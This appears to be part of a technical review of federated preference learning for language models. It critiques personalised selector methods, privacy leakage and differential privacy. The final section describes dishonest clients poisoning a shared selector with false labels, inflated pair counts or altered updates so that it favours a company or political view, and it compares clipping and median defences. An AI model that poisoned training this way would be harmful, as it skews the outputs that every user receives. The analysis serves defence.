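The simulated clients' preferences are clear and perfectly consistent, unlike people's, so the researchers also trained selectors on human data. They used 144,502 summary comparisons made by 34 of the annotators from Wu and colleagues' summarization benchmark. They tested each client's selector on 50 of that annotator's pairs, or 1,700 in total. The table gives the selectors' accuracy in percent for three base models, before local training and after 240 local steps.

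| Training before local steps | Qwen2-0.5B, before | After | Qwen2.5-1.5B, before | After | Gemma-2-2B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (own data only) | 51.24 | 54.59 | 49.59 | 61.12 | 58.53 | 67.71 |
| One central selector | 58.06 | 61.00 | 63.71 | 64.53 | 64.65 | 66.41 |
| FedBiscuit | 59.12 | 57.06 | – | – | – | – |
| Federated averaging | 60.82 | 63.00 | 67.88 | 68.53 | 71.29 | 71.47 |
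| FedGD | 60.59 | 64.41 | 68.65 | 70.29 | 70.29 | 72.35 |

FedGD beats ordinary averaging on all three base models, but by only 24, 30 and 15 of the 1,700 test pairs. Each lead could be due to chance. All three comparisons use the same annotators, so together they are weaker evidence than three separate experiments. FedBiscuit is much further behind, at 57.06%, although it has the same problem with small steps here.

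Accuracy also varies widely between annotators. On the smallest base model, its standard deviation is 9.10 points for ordinary averaging and 6.79 for FedGD. Most of this variation probably comes from the small test sets. With 50 pairs per annotator, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.8 points even if a method were equally accurate for everyone.

Local training adds far less here than in the simulation. FedGD gains 1.6 to 3.8 points, compared with 45 for the simulated clients in equal groups. These annotators may agree on most things, or their individual preferences may be too inconsistent or subtle for a small selector to learn. They labelled about 4,250 pairs each on average, far more than most users of a phone assistant would, so local training might help ordinary users even less.

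### What this means for labelling answers

A server that labels answers for one language model can't use the selectors that clients have adapted locally. It has to use a federated selector without local training, and those with half a billion parameters are only 59% to 61% accurate. At 60.82% accuracy, about 16,800 of the 42,782 labels in Wu and colleagues' summarization task would differ from a person's choice.

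If those mistakes were random, the language model could still learn from the labels, but the signal would be weak. The DPO loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.44, about half the value for a selector with 70% accuracy. The server would also need roughly four times as many labelled pairs to identify which kind of answer people prefer with the same confidence.

These figures make Wu and colleagues' summarization results harder to interpret. Their smallest selector gave Gemma-2B its best win rate, although larger base models predict people's choices better in the table above. Wu and colleagues trained their selectors with different settings and may have reached higher accuracy, since the July 2024 version reports 70%. But if the smallest selector agreed with annotators only about 61% of the time, the annotators' particular preferences probably contributed little to Gemma-2B's improvement.

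FedGD's shared selector can be even less useful to the server when clients have opposite tastes. With equal groups, it was right on 49.15% of pairs before local training, so its labels would be no better than random. It becomes useful only after local training on a client's device, where it could choose among several answers for that user. If it were 64.41% accurate in every comparison, a knockout among eight answers would select the user's favourite 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. At Gemma's 72.35% accuracy, the figure would be 38%.

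## Conditioning the selector on the client

Local training adapts a selector by changing its weights. Another approach keeps the weights fixed and gives the selector an extra input that describes the client whose choice it should predict. A new client supplies some labelled examples, and the system infers the description from them, so the client doesn't have to train anything. A server that has the description can also label answers for that client.

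### Predicting a group's answers from a few examples

*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) uses the examples themselves as the description of the client. Its clients are groups of people who answered the Pew surveys described earlier. One question is whether Germany has too much, too little or about the right amount of influence in the EU, and the data include the share of each group that chose each answer.

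Before training, a language model called Alpaca-7B turns every question, together with one of its answers, into a list of numbers $x$. A small transformer then receives $m$ of these lists with the group's shares $y$, plus further lists without shares, and predicts the missing ones. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i^g\mid x_{1:m}^g,\,y_{1:m}^g,\,x_i^g\big)\Big]$$

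where $g$ is the group and $n$ the number of its examples. The groups keep changing which questions serve as examples, so the transformer learns to infer a group's views from whatever answers it receives. A group that took no part in training only has to provide a few of its own answers.

The transformer comes from an earlier method, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains it centrally. Srewa and colleagues instead trained it by federated averaging on 60% of the groups and tested both versions on the other 40%. Their version, PluralLLM, converged after 634 rounds and central GPO after 1,180 epochs. They therefore claim 46% faster convergence, but each round contains six local epochs. By round 634, every group had trained for 3,804 epochs, more than three times as many as in the central version.

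Extra training may also explain PluralLLM's other main result, an alignment score about 4% higher than central GPO's on the held-out groups. Over the full experiment, each training group went through 7,800 epochs under PluralLLM and 1,300 under central GPO. The score compares predicted and actual shares by their Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when they match. The printed formula averages that distance, which would make higher scores worse, but Srewa and colleagues treat higher scores as better, so their program presumably subtracts the distance from one. The fairness index differed by only 0.04%, so federated training didn't make the predictor perform less evenly across groups.

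PluralLLM predicts shares for fixed survey options, and nobody has shown that it can choose between two freely written answers. Its predictors supplied the countries' rewards in the aggregation experiments described earlier. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) report in *APPA* that a newer adaptive rule improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging.

### Compressing a client into a vector

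Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, reduce a user's examples to a short vector $z$. In their method, VPL, an encoder takes several labelled pairs from one user and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in $z$. The system draws $z$ from that distribution, joins it to a representation of an answer, and passes the result to a reward model.

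Training adds a penalty for distributions that differ from a fixed one, the prior, which in VPL is a standard normal distribution. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2-1\big)$$

multiplied by a weight $\beta$. On simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, VPL predicted 74.75% of choices with a GPT-2 model, compared with 49.84% for an ordinary reward model. Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so a model without information about the user could do little better than guess.

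FedVPA-GP brings this idea to federated binary selectors. It comes from *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, which Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. For each preference pair, a client does the following:

1. It runs the base language model on both answers and takes the model's internal state at the last token of each.
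2. It subtracts the rejected answer's state from the chosen answer's state.
3. An encoder turns the difference into a mean and a variance for each of 32 numbers, and the client draws $z$.
4. A small network $f$ turns $z$ into two numbers and adds them to the selector's logits for A and B.

After 30 local steps, the client returns the trained parts along with the average mean and variance of its vectors. Those averages take only 256 bytes, but they give the server a description of the client's tastes. The added networks have about 0.9 million parameters, and a round takes 1.18 times as long as a round of FedDPO.

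In each of 50 rounds, the server averages the trained parts with equal weights. After the last round, it labels its language model's answers and runs DPO as in FedBiscuit, except that the selector also uses a client's $z$. Another small network converts $z$ into numbers that the server adds to the language model's input, so the same prompt can produce different answers for different clients.

### When the vector stops carrying information

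The encoder can avoid the penalty entirely by producing the standard normal distribution for every user. Then $z$ is only noise and the selector learns to ignore it, which is called posterior collapse. Koo and colleagues attribute it to each client having too few pairs, all of one kind, to learn a useful vector on its own.

Collapse also happens with pooled data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL centrally on four simulated user types, and the vector collapsed at every penalty weight they tried. With a three-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 57.03%, compared with 57.07% for a reward model without a vector. One reason they give is that the reward model already has the full prompt and answer, so it can fit the labels fairly well without $z$.

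When the chosen and rejected labels in each of a user's pairs were swapped, a working encoder reversed the sign of the mean and left the variance almost unchanged, while a collapsed encoder gave the same output as before. Training the encoder to reverse the mean and preserve the variance under this swap raised accuracy on the four user types to 61.56%.

FedVPA-GP has two other remedies. One replaces the standard normal prior with a weighted mixture of other clients' distributions. Suppose a client's distribution has mean 3 and variance 1. Under the standard prior, its penalty is 4.5. If half the mixture comes from a peer with the same distribution and half from a peer centred on −3, the penalty is about 0.69. If the first peer has 90% of the weight, the penalty is about 0.11. Each client learns these weights itself using Gumbel-softmax, which makes a noisy choice among peers trainable.

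The other remedy pulls clients of different kinds apart. The server divides the clients' average vectors into two clusters of equal size and assigns each cluster a reference vector, called a prototype. For a client with prototype $p$, the added loss is

$$\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert PP^{T}-I\rVert^2$$

where the rows of $P$ are the two prototypes. The first term pulls the client's vector towards its prototype, and the other keeps the prototypes at right angles.

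Koo and colleagues show plots in which the vectors of the two kinds of client separate clearly. The loss almost guarantees this if the encoder can distinguish their data, because the term that pulls vectors towards the prototypes has a weight of 1, while the prior penalty has a weight of only 0.01. Separation also doesn't show that the selector uses the vectors. In one of Kim and Kim's experiments with two user types, 88% of the numbers in VPL's vector varied between users, but accuracy was 62.37% with the vector and 62.25% without it.

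### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

Koo and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons in which some pairs concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. Half the simulated clients held only helpfulness pairs, and the other half held only harmlessness pairs. A GPT-4-class model judged the language model's answers after training against its answers before training. The table gives win rates in percent for Gemma-2B. FedVPL is VPL trained by federated averaging, without FedVPA-GP's two remedies.

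| Method | 10 clients: helpful | 10 clients: harmless | 100 clients: helpful | 100 clients: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 52.34 | 83.12 | 41.22 | 75.33 |
| FedBiscuit | 51.65 | 82.45 | 43.44 | 76.05 |
| FedVPL | 66.82 | 89.15 | 53.25 | 80.42 |
| FedVPA-GP | 73.21 | 96.34 | 60.15 | 92.45 |

With 100 clients, FedVPA-GP leads FedBiscuit by about 16 points on both measures. It also leads in all the other settings, including those with the smaller Qwen-2-0.5B.

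The evaluation isn't precise enough to justify two decimal places. Each evaluation uses at most 30 test samples, so a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Averaging several runs on the same prompts wouldn't remove the error from having so few prompts. Koo and colleagues report errors of about two points.

The judge always received the trained model's answer as A, so any position bias affects every figure, and 50% may not mean "no change". The only judging instruction in the paper is to choose which response is "more helpful and harmless". The two measures are called helpfulness and harmlessness, but with that instruction the judge would apply the same standard to both.

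FedBiscuit may also have had too little training. Koo and colleagues list 50 rounds for selector training, while Wu and colleagues' warm-up alone takes 150 rounds with three selectors. If FedBiscuit ran for the same 50 rounds, it completed only a third of that warm-up.

FedVPL's results are harder to explain because its vectors supposedly collapsed, yet with 100 clients it scores almost ten points above FedBiscuit on helpfulness. If the vectors carried no information, this part of the gain must come from another difference between the methods.

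### What the printed formula can do

Koo and colleagues give this formula for the selector:

$$\text{logits}(y_1,y_2\mid z)=\text{logits}_{\text{base}}(y_1,y_2)+f(z)$$

As before, only the lead of A over B matters. Let $\ell(y_1,y_2)$ be the lead from the base logits when $y_1$ comes first, and let $b(z)$ be the difference between the two numbers in $f(z)$. The full lead is then $\ell(y_1,y_2)+b(z)$. Since $b(z)$ doesn't depend on the answers, a fixed client vector adds a position bias, making the selector more or less inclined to choose the first answer regardless of what that answer says.

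To see the problem in the wine-stain example, suppose the shared selector gives the short answer a lead of 0.3 in either position, and a new client prefers the long one. The table compares the printed formula with a version in which $z$ changes the value of the short answer itself. Each number is the lead of the answer that comes first.

| Order | Shared selector | $z$ adds −1 to the first answer's lead | $z$ adds −1 to the short answer's lead |
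|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer first | 0.3, picks short | −0.7, picks long | −0.7, picks long |
| Long answer first | −0.3, picks short | −1.3, picks short | 0.7, picks long |

Under the printed formula, the selector picks the second answer in both orders. Averaging over the orders removes $b(z)$ and leaves the shared preference for the short answer, so no fixed value of $z$ can reverse which content the selector prefers.

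This suggests another cause of collapse. If the client's data include the pair in both orders, adding −1 to the first answer's lead raises the average loss from 0.85 to 0.97. Unless the shared selector has a position bias to correct, the best value of $b(z)$ is zero, so a client-level vector is useless to the selector even with unlimited data. The penalty then pushes the encoder to stop producing one.

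VPL doesn't have this problem, because its reward model combines $z$ with each answer's representation in a network with hidden layers. The same $z$ can therefore raise the score of a long answer and lower that of a short one. Without the hidden layers, the reward model would be linear, so $z$ would add the same amount to both scores and the vector would again cancel out.

### Where else the vector enters

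During training, the paper's pseudocode computes a new $z$ for every pair from that pair's chosen and rejected answers, instead of keeping $z$ fixed for each client. The encoder's input therefore depends on the label the selector has to predict. In VPL, by contrast, the vector comes from other pairs labelled by the same user.

The difference between the chosen and rejected states can reveal the correct letter without revealing any preference. The base model's internal state at the end of answer B differs from its state at the end of answer A for reasons unrelated to quality, since B comes later in the text. Suppose one number in that state is always 1 after answer A and 2 after answer B. Chosen minus rejected is then −1 whenever the label is A and +1 whenever it is B, so $f(z)$ could use this number to raise the correct logit every time. The pull towards the client's prototype works against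 such a shortcut but may not eliminate it.

One training setting makes the shortcut more likely. For Qwen-2-0.5B, Koo and colleagues drop the base logits half the time so that $z$ has to carry "the full predictive signal". In those steps, a $z$ that described only the client would produce the same letter for every pair, so if the labels are evenly divided between A and B, the selector can beat guessing only by using information about the particular pair.

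The server has no human labels, and the pseudocode lists the client's average vector as one source of $z$. Averaging over pairs labelled A and pairs labelled B would cancel the −1s and +1s in the example. The selector would then lose any benefit it gained from those values in training when it labels the server's answers.

According to the appendix, clients also train LoRA adapters during selector training. The adapters can change which content the selector prefers, but the server averages them across clients, so they can't give it opposite preferences for different values of $z$. The language model receives $z$ in a form that could change the content of its answers, but its DPO labels come from the selector. If the selector follows the printed formula, a client's average vector only adds position bias to these labels, so two clients' labels would favour the same kind of answer and differ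 only in noise.

The win rates may therefore come from a better shared selector, from the prompts used for each group, or from a program that differs from the formula. Koo and colleagues don't report the selector's accuracy on new pairs, which would help distinguish these explanations. A direct test would be to give the selector the same pairs, in both orders, with a helpfulness client's vector and then with a harmlessness client's. Swapping the vectors when the language model answers test prompts would show whether the model uses them. If the win rates stayed the same, the gains wouldn't be due to personalisation.

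### Clients that took no part in training

Koo and colleagues trained on ten clients, five of each kind, and evaluated on ten new ones. Each new client ran the encoder on its own labelled pairs to obtain a vector, without changing any weights. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Method | Helpful: old clients | Helpful: new clients | Harmless: old clients | Harmless: new clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
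| FedDPO | 46.35 | 47.27 | 78.62 | 79.15 |
| FedBiscuit | 47.32 | 47.62 | 79.25 | 78.42 |
| FedVPL | 56.23 | 49.25 | 83.82 | 75.21 |
| FedVPA-GP | 65.28 | 63.16 | 94.25 | 91.23 |

FedVPA-GP loses only two or three points on new clients. A working client vector would produce this result, but a language model that ignored the vector would also do about equally well on both sets of clients, as FedDPO and FedBiscuit do. FedVPL loses seven to nine points, which suggests that its vectors did affect the answers, unless the difference is due to the small test.

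The new clients also belonged to the same two types as the old ones, so the encoder only had to recognise a familiar type, whereas PluralLLM had to predict the views of real groups that were absent from training. Koo and colleagues don't test how the number of labelled pairs from a new client affects the results, which matters for a user who has labelled only a handful. Poddar and colleagues imagine asking each user between two and eight questions from a fixed list. In their simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance.

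### Two artificial groups and real users

HH-RLHF isn't a clear test of conflicting preferences. Its helpfulness pairs come from conversations in which people asked for help, and its harmlessness pairs mostly from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. No two clients label the same pair in opposite ways. A single selector could satisfy both groups by favouring useful answers to ordinary requests and careful answers to provocations, and it could tell the two apart from the conversation alone. The encoder may likewise separate clients by the kind of conversation in their data rather than by what they prefer.

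Koo and colleagues also used two prototypes because they knew there were two groups, but they did vary the groups' sizes. With eight helpfulness clients and two harmlessness clients, FedVPA-GP still scored 68.25% and 87.23% with Qwen-2-0.5B, compared with 66.45% and 89.21% for equal groups. This is surprising because, if all ten clients are clustered into two groups of equal size, at least three of the eight helpfulness clients get the wrong prototype. Either wrong prototypes do little harm, or the results don't depend much on the vectors.

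Real users rarely belong to one type. The same person may want a blunt answer about a recipe and a cautious one about a rash, so an average over all their pairs could describe neither preference well. Prototypes at right angles are also an odd way to represent people who disagree completely, since Kim and Kim's working encoder gave users with reversed choices opposite vectors. The previous section's simulated clients, who disagree about level and humour, would be a better test, because the selector can't infer from the question which answer a client prefers.

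Treating harmlessness as a personal taste is also risky. If the vector worked as intended, a client whose pairs rewarded only helpfulness could receive a language model that handles dangerous requests less carefully. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that strong personalisation could reinforce harmful biases and call for separate safety guardrails. A developer could apply those guardrails to every client and use the vector only for matters such as length, level and tone.

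## What the system leaks and how dishonest clients can distort it

Federated training keeps each client's preference pairs on the client's own device, but information about them can still leak. The server receives updates computed from these pairs, and clients receive selectors that those updates have changed. Hiding the updates and limiting what the selector reveals require extra steps.

Wu and colleagues write in their ethics statement that "robust privacy measures are in place" to stop other clients from inferring anything about a client's data. However, the procedures they give for FedBis and FedBiscuit contain no such measures, though they recommend one, secure aggregation, in an appendix.

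### What an update reveals

A very simple preference model shows how an update can give away a choice. Huang, Hu and colleagues, in *Federated Linear Dueling Bandits*, describe each answer by a list of features $\phi$ and score it with a weighted sum of them. Clients upload gradients, which tell the server how to adjust the weights, and keep the answers and choices to themselves. If a user prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, and the model gave that choice a probability of $p$, the gradient of the loss is

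$$-(1-p)\big(\phi(y_w)-\phi(y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the features are length and humour, and the preferred answer is two units shorter and one unit funnier. With $p=60\%$, the gradient is $-0.4\times(-2,1)=(0.8,-0.4)$. The signs show that the user chose the shorter, funnier answer. Adding up gradients from many comparisons obscures this information, but Huang and colleagues' method also allows an upload after every choice, so an upload may cover only one comparison.

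A FedBis update is harder to interpret, because it combines 960 training examples and changes a language model with many layers. But the server can compare the selector it sent out with the copy the client returns. If the copy favours short answers more than the original did, the client probably prefers short answers. In the summarization benchmark, one client has a single preference pair, so its whole update comes from one choice.

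Updates may also expose the text of a question. Yang and colleagues cite work that recovered training text from gradients, and they name the labels and outcomes of individual cases as the main leak from shared reward models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a server might infer a client's preferences from its returned selector, but don't measure how accurately.

### Hiding updates in a sum

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the clients' updates without seeing any of them individually. Suppose two clients hold the numbers 12 and 30, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as on a two-digit counter. The clients agree on a random number that the server doesn't know, such as 95:

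- The first client adds it and sends 7, because $12+95=107$.
- The second client subtracts it and sends 35, because $30-95=-65$.
- The server adds 7 and 35 and gets 42, the correct total.

The server learns nothing from 7 or 35 alone, because every value from 0 to 99 was equally likely. With more clients, each pair shares its own random numbers, one for every number in the update. Practical protocols also let the server complete the sum if a phone loses its connection.

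The server still learns the total, and so do the clients when they receive the next selector. If only two clients take part, each can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's. The total can also consist mostly of one very large client's update. In the summarization benchmark, the largest client supplies about 68% of the average when it takes part, if the server weights clients by their amount of data and normalises the weights.

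Secure aggregation also depends on the other participants being genuine. A server that secretly controlled four of the five clients in a round could subtract their updates from the total and recover the fifth client's update.

### Why grouping weakens secure aggregation

FedBiscuit's server needs a separate sum for each selector because each group of clients trains its own selector. If only one sampled client belongs to a group, that group's sum is that client's update.

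This happens often in the summarization benchmark, where the server draws five clients per round. With three equal groups, there are $3^5=243$ ways to assign the five clients to groups:

| Clients per group, in any order | Ways | Is any client alone in its group? |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 3 | No |
| 3, 2, 0 | 60 | No |
| 4, 1, 0 | 30 | Yes |
| 3, 1, 1 | 60 | Yes |
| 2, 2, 1 | 90 | Yes |

If all 243 group assignments are equally likely, at least one client is alone in its group in 180 of them, or 74%. The exact figure for 53 clients in groups of 18, 18 and 17 is slightly higher, at 75.5%, because the server can't draw the same client twice. Secure aggregation therefore fails to hide at least one client's update in about 264 of the 350 rounds after warm-up. On average, each client is alone in its group six or seven times over those 350 rounds.

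More selectors make this worse. With five groups and five sampled clients, at least one client is alone in its group in about 93% of rounds. Sampling more clients helps. In the question-answering benchmark, with ten clients per round and three groups, this happens in about 24% of rounds.

A phone company could solve the problem by drawing hundreds of users per round, but a federation of nine hospitals in three equal groups can never combine more than three hospitals' updates in one sum. The server could also wait for updates from several clients in a group before requesting their sum, but that would slow training.

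FedBiscuit's server also receives every client's validation losses, which it uses to assign clients to groups. With three selectors and seven regroupings, it collects 21 losses from each client in the summarization task. Secure aggregation can't hide them, because the server has to know which client reported which loss. The server can also run the selectors on its own answer pairs to learn what each group prefers, which tells it something about the tastes of every client in that group.

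Clients could instead choose their groups privately. Each would upload an update for every selector, with zeros for the ones it hadn't trained, and the server would see only the sums. If a group had only one client, the server would still see that client's update but wouldn't know whose it was. With three selectors, this would triple the amount of data each client uploads, and the server could no longer use individual losses to balance the groups.

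FedVPA-GP, the method in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, also gives each client a description of every other client's tastes. A sum over all clients would not be enough, because the prior weights each peer separately. Among ten hospitals, each would receive nine descriptions. Removing the names might not help much, because a hospital may recognise a competitor with unusual preferences.

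### What the finished models reveal

Even if the server never sees an individual update, someone may be able to tell from a trained model whether a particular preference pair was in its training data. This is called membership inference. It matters when taking part is itself sensitive, for example if all the pairs come from patients at one clinic.

*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) measured this risk for language models trained on preference pairs with DPO and for models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. It compared each trained model's probabilities for the two answers in a pair with those of the model before preference training.

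They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that their test scores a random training pair higher than a random pair from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For Mistral-7B, trained on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the AUC was 0.93 with DPO and 0.52 with reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning also received a higher average score from the reward model, so less leakage didn't mean lower measured quality in this case.

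The result depends on the task. When the researchers tested only the chosen answers, the AUC for Mistral-7B with DPO was 0.80 on Stack Exchange but 0.58 on film reviews. They think the film-review task, which only requires a positive tone, is easy enough for a large model to learn without memorising examples.

These findings suggest that FedBis has an advantage over FedDPO. FedDPO trains the language model directly on clients' pairs, as was done in the case with an AUC of 0.93. In FedBis, the pairs affect the language model only through the selector, much as they do through a reward model in reinforcement learning.

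The selector may be a bigger risk, because it trains directly on the private pairs and clients download it repeatedly. Feng and colleagues tested the final language models, not the reward models, so their low figure for reinforcement learning doesn't show that a selector is safe to share. They also argue that smaller datasets carry a higher risk. The client with a single pair trains on it over and over, which could make the selector unusually confident about that pair.

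### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one client's data can change the result of training. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, use the user-level version. Take two collections of data, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in the data of one client. For a training method $M$ and every set of possible results $S$,

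$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

$\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much your data can change the chance of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, about three in a million in most of the experiments. If a result has a 10% chance without your data and $\varepsilon$ is 1, your data can raise that chance to at most 27%, ignoring $\delta$.

Epsilon also limits how sure an observer can become that you took part. An observer who starts with even odds can become at most 73% sure when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and at most 98% sure when it is 4. Differential privacy doesn't stop a selector from learning that most people like short answers, even if you do too.

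To provide this guarantee in federated training, each client first clips its update, shrinking it if its length exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1, an update of $(3,4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(0.6,0.8)$. The clients or the server then add enough random noise to hide the presence or absence of any single clipped update. Training for more rounds requires more noise to keep the same $\varepsilon$, because each round reveals a little more information.

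Noise is a serious problem in a small federation. The smallest adapter in the earlier cost table contains about 540,000 numbers. If each number in the sum receives noise with a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit, the total noise has a length of about $\sqrt{540{,}000}=735$ times the limit, while five clients' updates can add up to at most five times the limit. With 10,000 clients per round, the updates could add up to 10,000 times the limit, and the noise would stay the same. Some of the noise cancels out over many rounds, but not nearly enough to make five clients per round sufficient.

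Grouping can also leave an update with too little noise. Clients that use secure aggregation can each add a small part of the noise, so that only the sum has the full amount. If five clients divide the noise equally and one is alone in its group, the noise in its update has only 45% of the intended standard deviation.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) measured how noise affects language models trained on preference data with DPO. At $\varepsilon=4$, the win rate fell from 59.1% to 45.8% for Llama-3-8B, by 4.5 percentage points for Qwen-3-4B, and by 3.8 points for Gemma-2-2B. The noise reduced the AUC of Feng and colleagues' test only from 0.74 to 0.70 for Qwen and from 0.70 to 0.62 for Llama.

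Those models were trained on centrally collected data, and the privacy guarantee covered each preference pair separately. This protects someone who contributes many pairs much less than user-level privacy would. The smallest client in the question-answering benchmark holds 260 pairs, so an $\varepsilon$ of 4 per pair guarantees only an $\varepsilon$ of 1,040 for the whole client, which is no meaningful protection. Wu and colleagues don't report a selector's accuracy under either kind of privacy.

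### Protecting only the choice

When an assistant runs in a company's data centre, only the user's choice is still private, and protecting it can be much simpler. The phone could report the true choice with 73% probability and the opposite choice otherwise, which gives the choice an $\varepsilon$ of 1.

The company can still learn what people prefer on average. If 70% of users prefer the short answer, about 59% of the reports will favour it, and the company can calculate the true share because it knows how often phones report the wrong choice. But it needs more than five times as many reports for the same precision in this example. The protection also weakens as one user reports more choices. Gao and Yang mention a 2025 method, AUP-RLHF, that protects all of a user's labels together. They object that protecting only labels leaves prompts and answers exposed, but this matters less if the company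 already has them.

### Returning scores instead of a model

Clients can also send feedback on texts that the server has written, so that they don't have to train or return a model. Hou and colleagues' method, POPri, works this way. Its goal is to produce artificial text that resembles the clients' private text, which the server can then use to train a small model for predicting the next word. Each round has five steps:

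1. The server's language model, Llama-3-8B, writes ten texts for each of 1,800 prompts.
2. The server sends each participating client a numerical representation of every text.
3. The client scores each text by its similarity to the client's own data.
4. The client clips its list of 18,000 scores to a length of 1, adds its part of the noise, and sends the list through secure aggregation.
5. For each prompt, the server labels the highest-scoring text as preferred and the fifth-highest as rejected, then trains its language model on these pairs with DPO.

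The fifth-highest-scoring text worked better than the lowest-scoring one. The model learns little from a very poor text, while noise can easily reverse the order of the two best texts.

They tested POPri on abstracts of biology papers, treating each abstract as a client. The table shows the percentage of next tokens that the small model predicted correctly at $\varepsilon=1$.

| Training | Accuracy |
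|---|---|
| None | 60.6 |
| Federated averaging with noise | 61.7 |
| POPri | 68.6 |
| Private text without noise | 72.2 |

POPri achieved about 69% of the improvement possible without privacy protection, compared with 9% for noisy federated averaging. Each client uploaded 18,000 numbers per round instead of 82 million and needed 0.01 seconds of GPU time instead of 4.8. The server did far more work, using nearly four hours of GPU time per round. The reduction in uploads would be smaller compared with FedBis, whose smallest adapter has about 540,000 numbers.

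POPri's scores measure similarity between texts, not people's preferences, so these results don't show that POPri can learn them. But clients could return votes on the server's answer pairs in the same way. Suppose 1,000 clients each vote +1 or −1 on 100 pairs. Each client's vector of 100 votes has Euclidean length 10, so clipping it to length 1 reduces each vote to 0.1. If 70% of clients prefer the first answer in a pair, the votes on that pair add up to $1{,}000\times0.1\times(0.7-0.3)=40$. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hardly matter. With five clients, the expected total would be 0.2, and the noise would largely determine the label.

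Few users would want to judge 100 extra pairs. A phone could vote on its owner's behalf with a selector trained on the owner's past choices, but selectors trained on only one client's data were right less than 60% of the time in the FedGD simulations. Votes from thousands of phones might still give a useful total if the selectors' mistakes were mostly independent.

Hou and colleagues name Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's speech recognition as examples of models on users' devices. They don't describe either as training a preference selector, and no company appears to have announced a product that does.

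### Artificial preference pairs

Gao and Yang's own method, DPPrefSyn, turns private preference pairs into artificial ones that a developer can reuse without further loss of privacy. A public model represents each answer, together with its prompt, as a list of numbers. The developer subtracts the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's list, reduces the result to 20 numbers, and divides the pairs into five clusters. The developer then trains a small reward model for each cluster, and adds noise at each stage.

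The developer next has a language model write five answers to each of a set of public prompts. For each prompt, the developer picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and uses that cluster's reward model to choose the best and worst answers. The model for a cluster with 20% of the private pairs therefore labels about 20% of the prompts. FedBiscuit also labels machine-written answers with several models, but it uses a majority vote, so a minority can be outvoted every time.

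Each reward model has only 20 weights, so it needs far less total noise than an adapter with hundreds of thousands. On the public HH-RLHF dataset, a small language model trained on the artificial pairs had a win rate of 56.5% at $\varepsilon=2$ and 57.5% without noise. The same model trained on the real pairs with privacy noise had a win rate of 37.0%.

Most of this advantage probably came from the artificial answers, not from the preference labels. Before DPO, the researchers trained the small model to imitate the preferred answers, and this alone raised its win rate to 55.2%. Which model writes the answers also matters a great deal. The table shows win rates (%) after DPO on another dataset, OpenAssistant. All columns except the first are for $\varepsilon=4$.

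| Model trained | Real pairs, no noise | Real pairs | Artificial pairs, Qwen writes | Artificial pairs, Llama writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 59.4 | 54.9 | 86.5 | 51.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33.9 | 30.1 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.1 | 45.8 | 60.3 | 42.3 |

With Llama as the writer, artificial pairs did worse than noisy training on real pairs for two of the three models. Gao and Yang report that their method still performs best when all methods use the same prompts or the same writer, but it doesn't do so with every writer.

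DPPrefSyn's artificial pairs limit what the final model reveals. Feng and colleagues' test had an AUC of about 0.51 on models trained with these pairs, close to guessing. However, the developer has to collect all the real pairs first, so users' data doesn't stay on their devices. A federated version might be possible, because clients could compute their own differences between answers and contribute to sums, but Gao and Yang don't test one.

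### False labels, altered updates and false losses

The server has no access to a client's labelling or training, so it can't check whether the client did either honestly. A dishonest client could train its selector to favour a particular company or political view, and the language model's output would then reflect that preference for every user. A faulty program could cause similar damage by accident.

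A client that trains normally on false labels has about as much influence as an honest client with the preferences those labels express. If the server weights clients by the number of pairs they claim to have, a dishonest client can gain more influence by overstating that number, because the server can't count the pairs.

A client can also return an update that didn't come from normal training. Ordinary averaging doesn't limit how much such an update changes the result. Clipping limits each client's contribution, and Hou and colleagues note that it also keeps clients with a lot of data from outweighing the rest. Robust averaging goes further by reducing the effect of unusual values, for example by taking the median.

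The next table shows what each rule does to a single weight in two rounds with five clients. In one round, four honest clients change the weight by 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12, and a dishonest client changes it by −10. In the other, all five are honest, but three change it by 0.10 and two by −0.10.

| Rule | One altered update | Honest minority of two |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.92 | 0.02 |
| Average after clipping at 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
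| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The median removes the dishonest client's influence, but also the honest minority's. Clipping leaves the dishonest client with some influence but keeps the minority's contribution, so it seems the better default for a system meant to learn what different people want.

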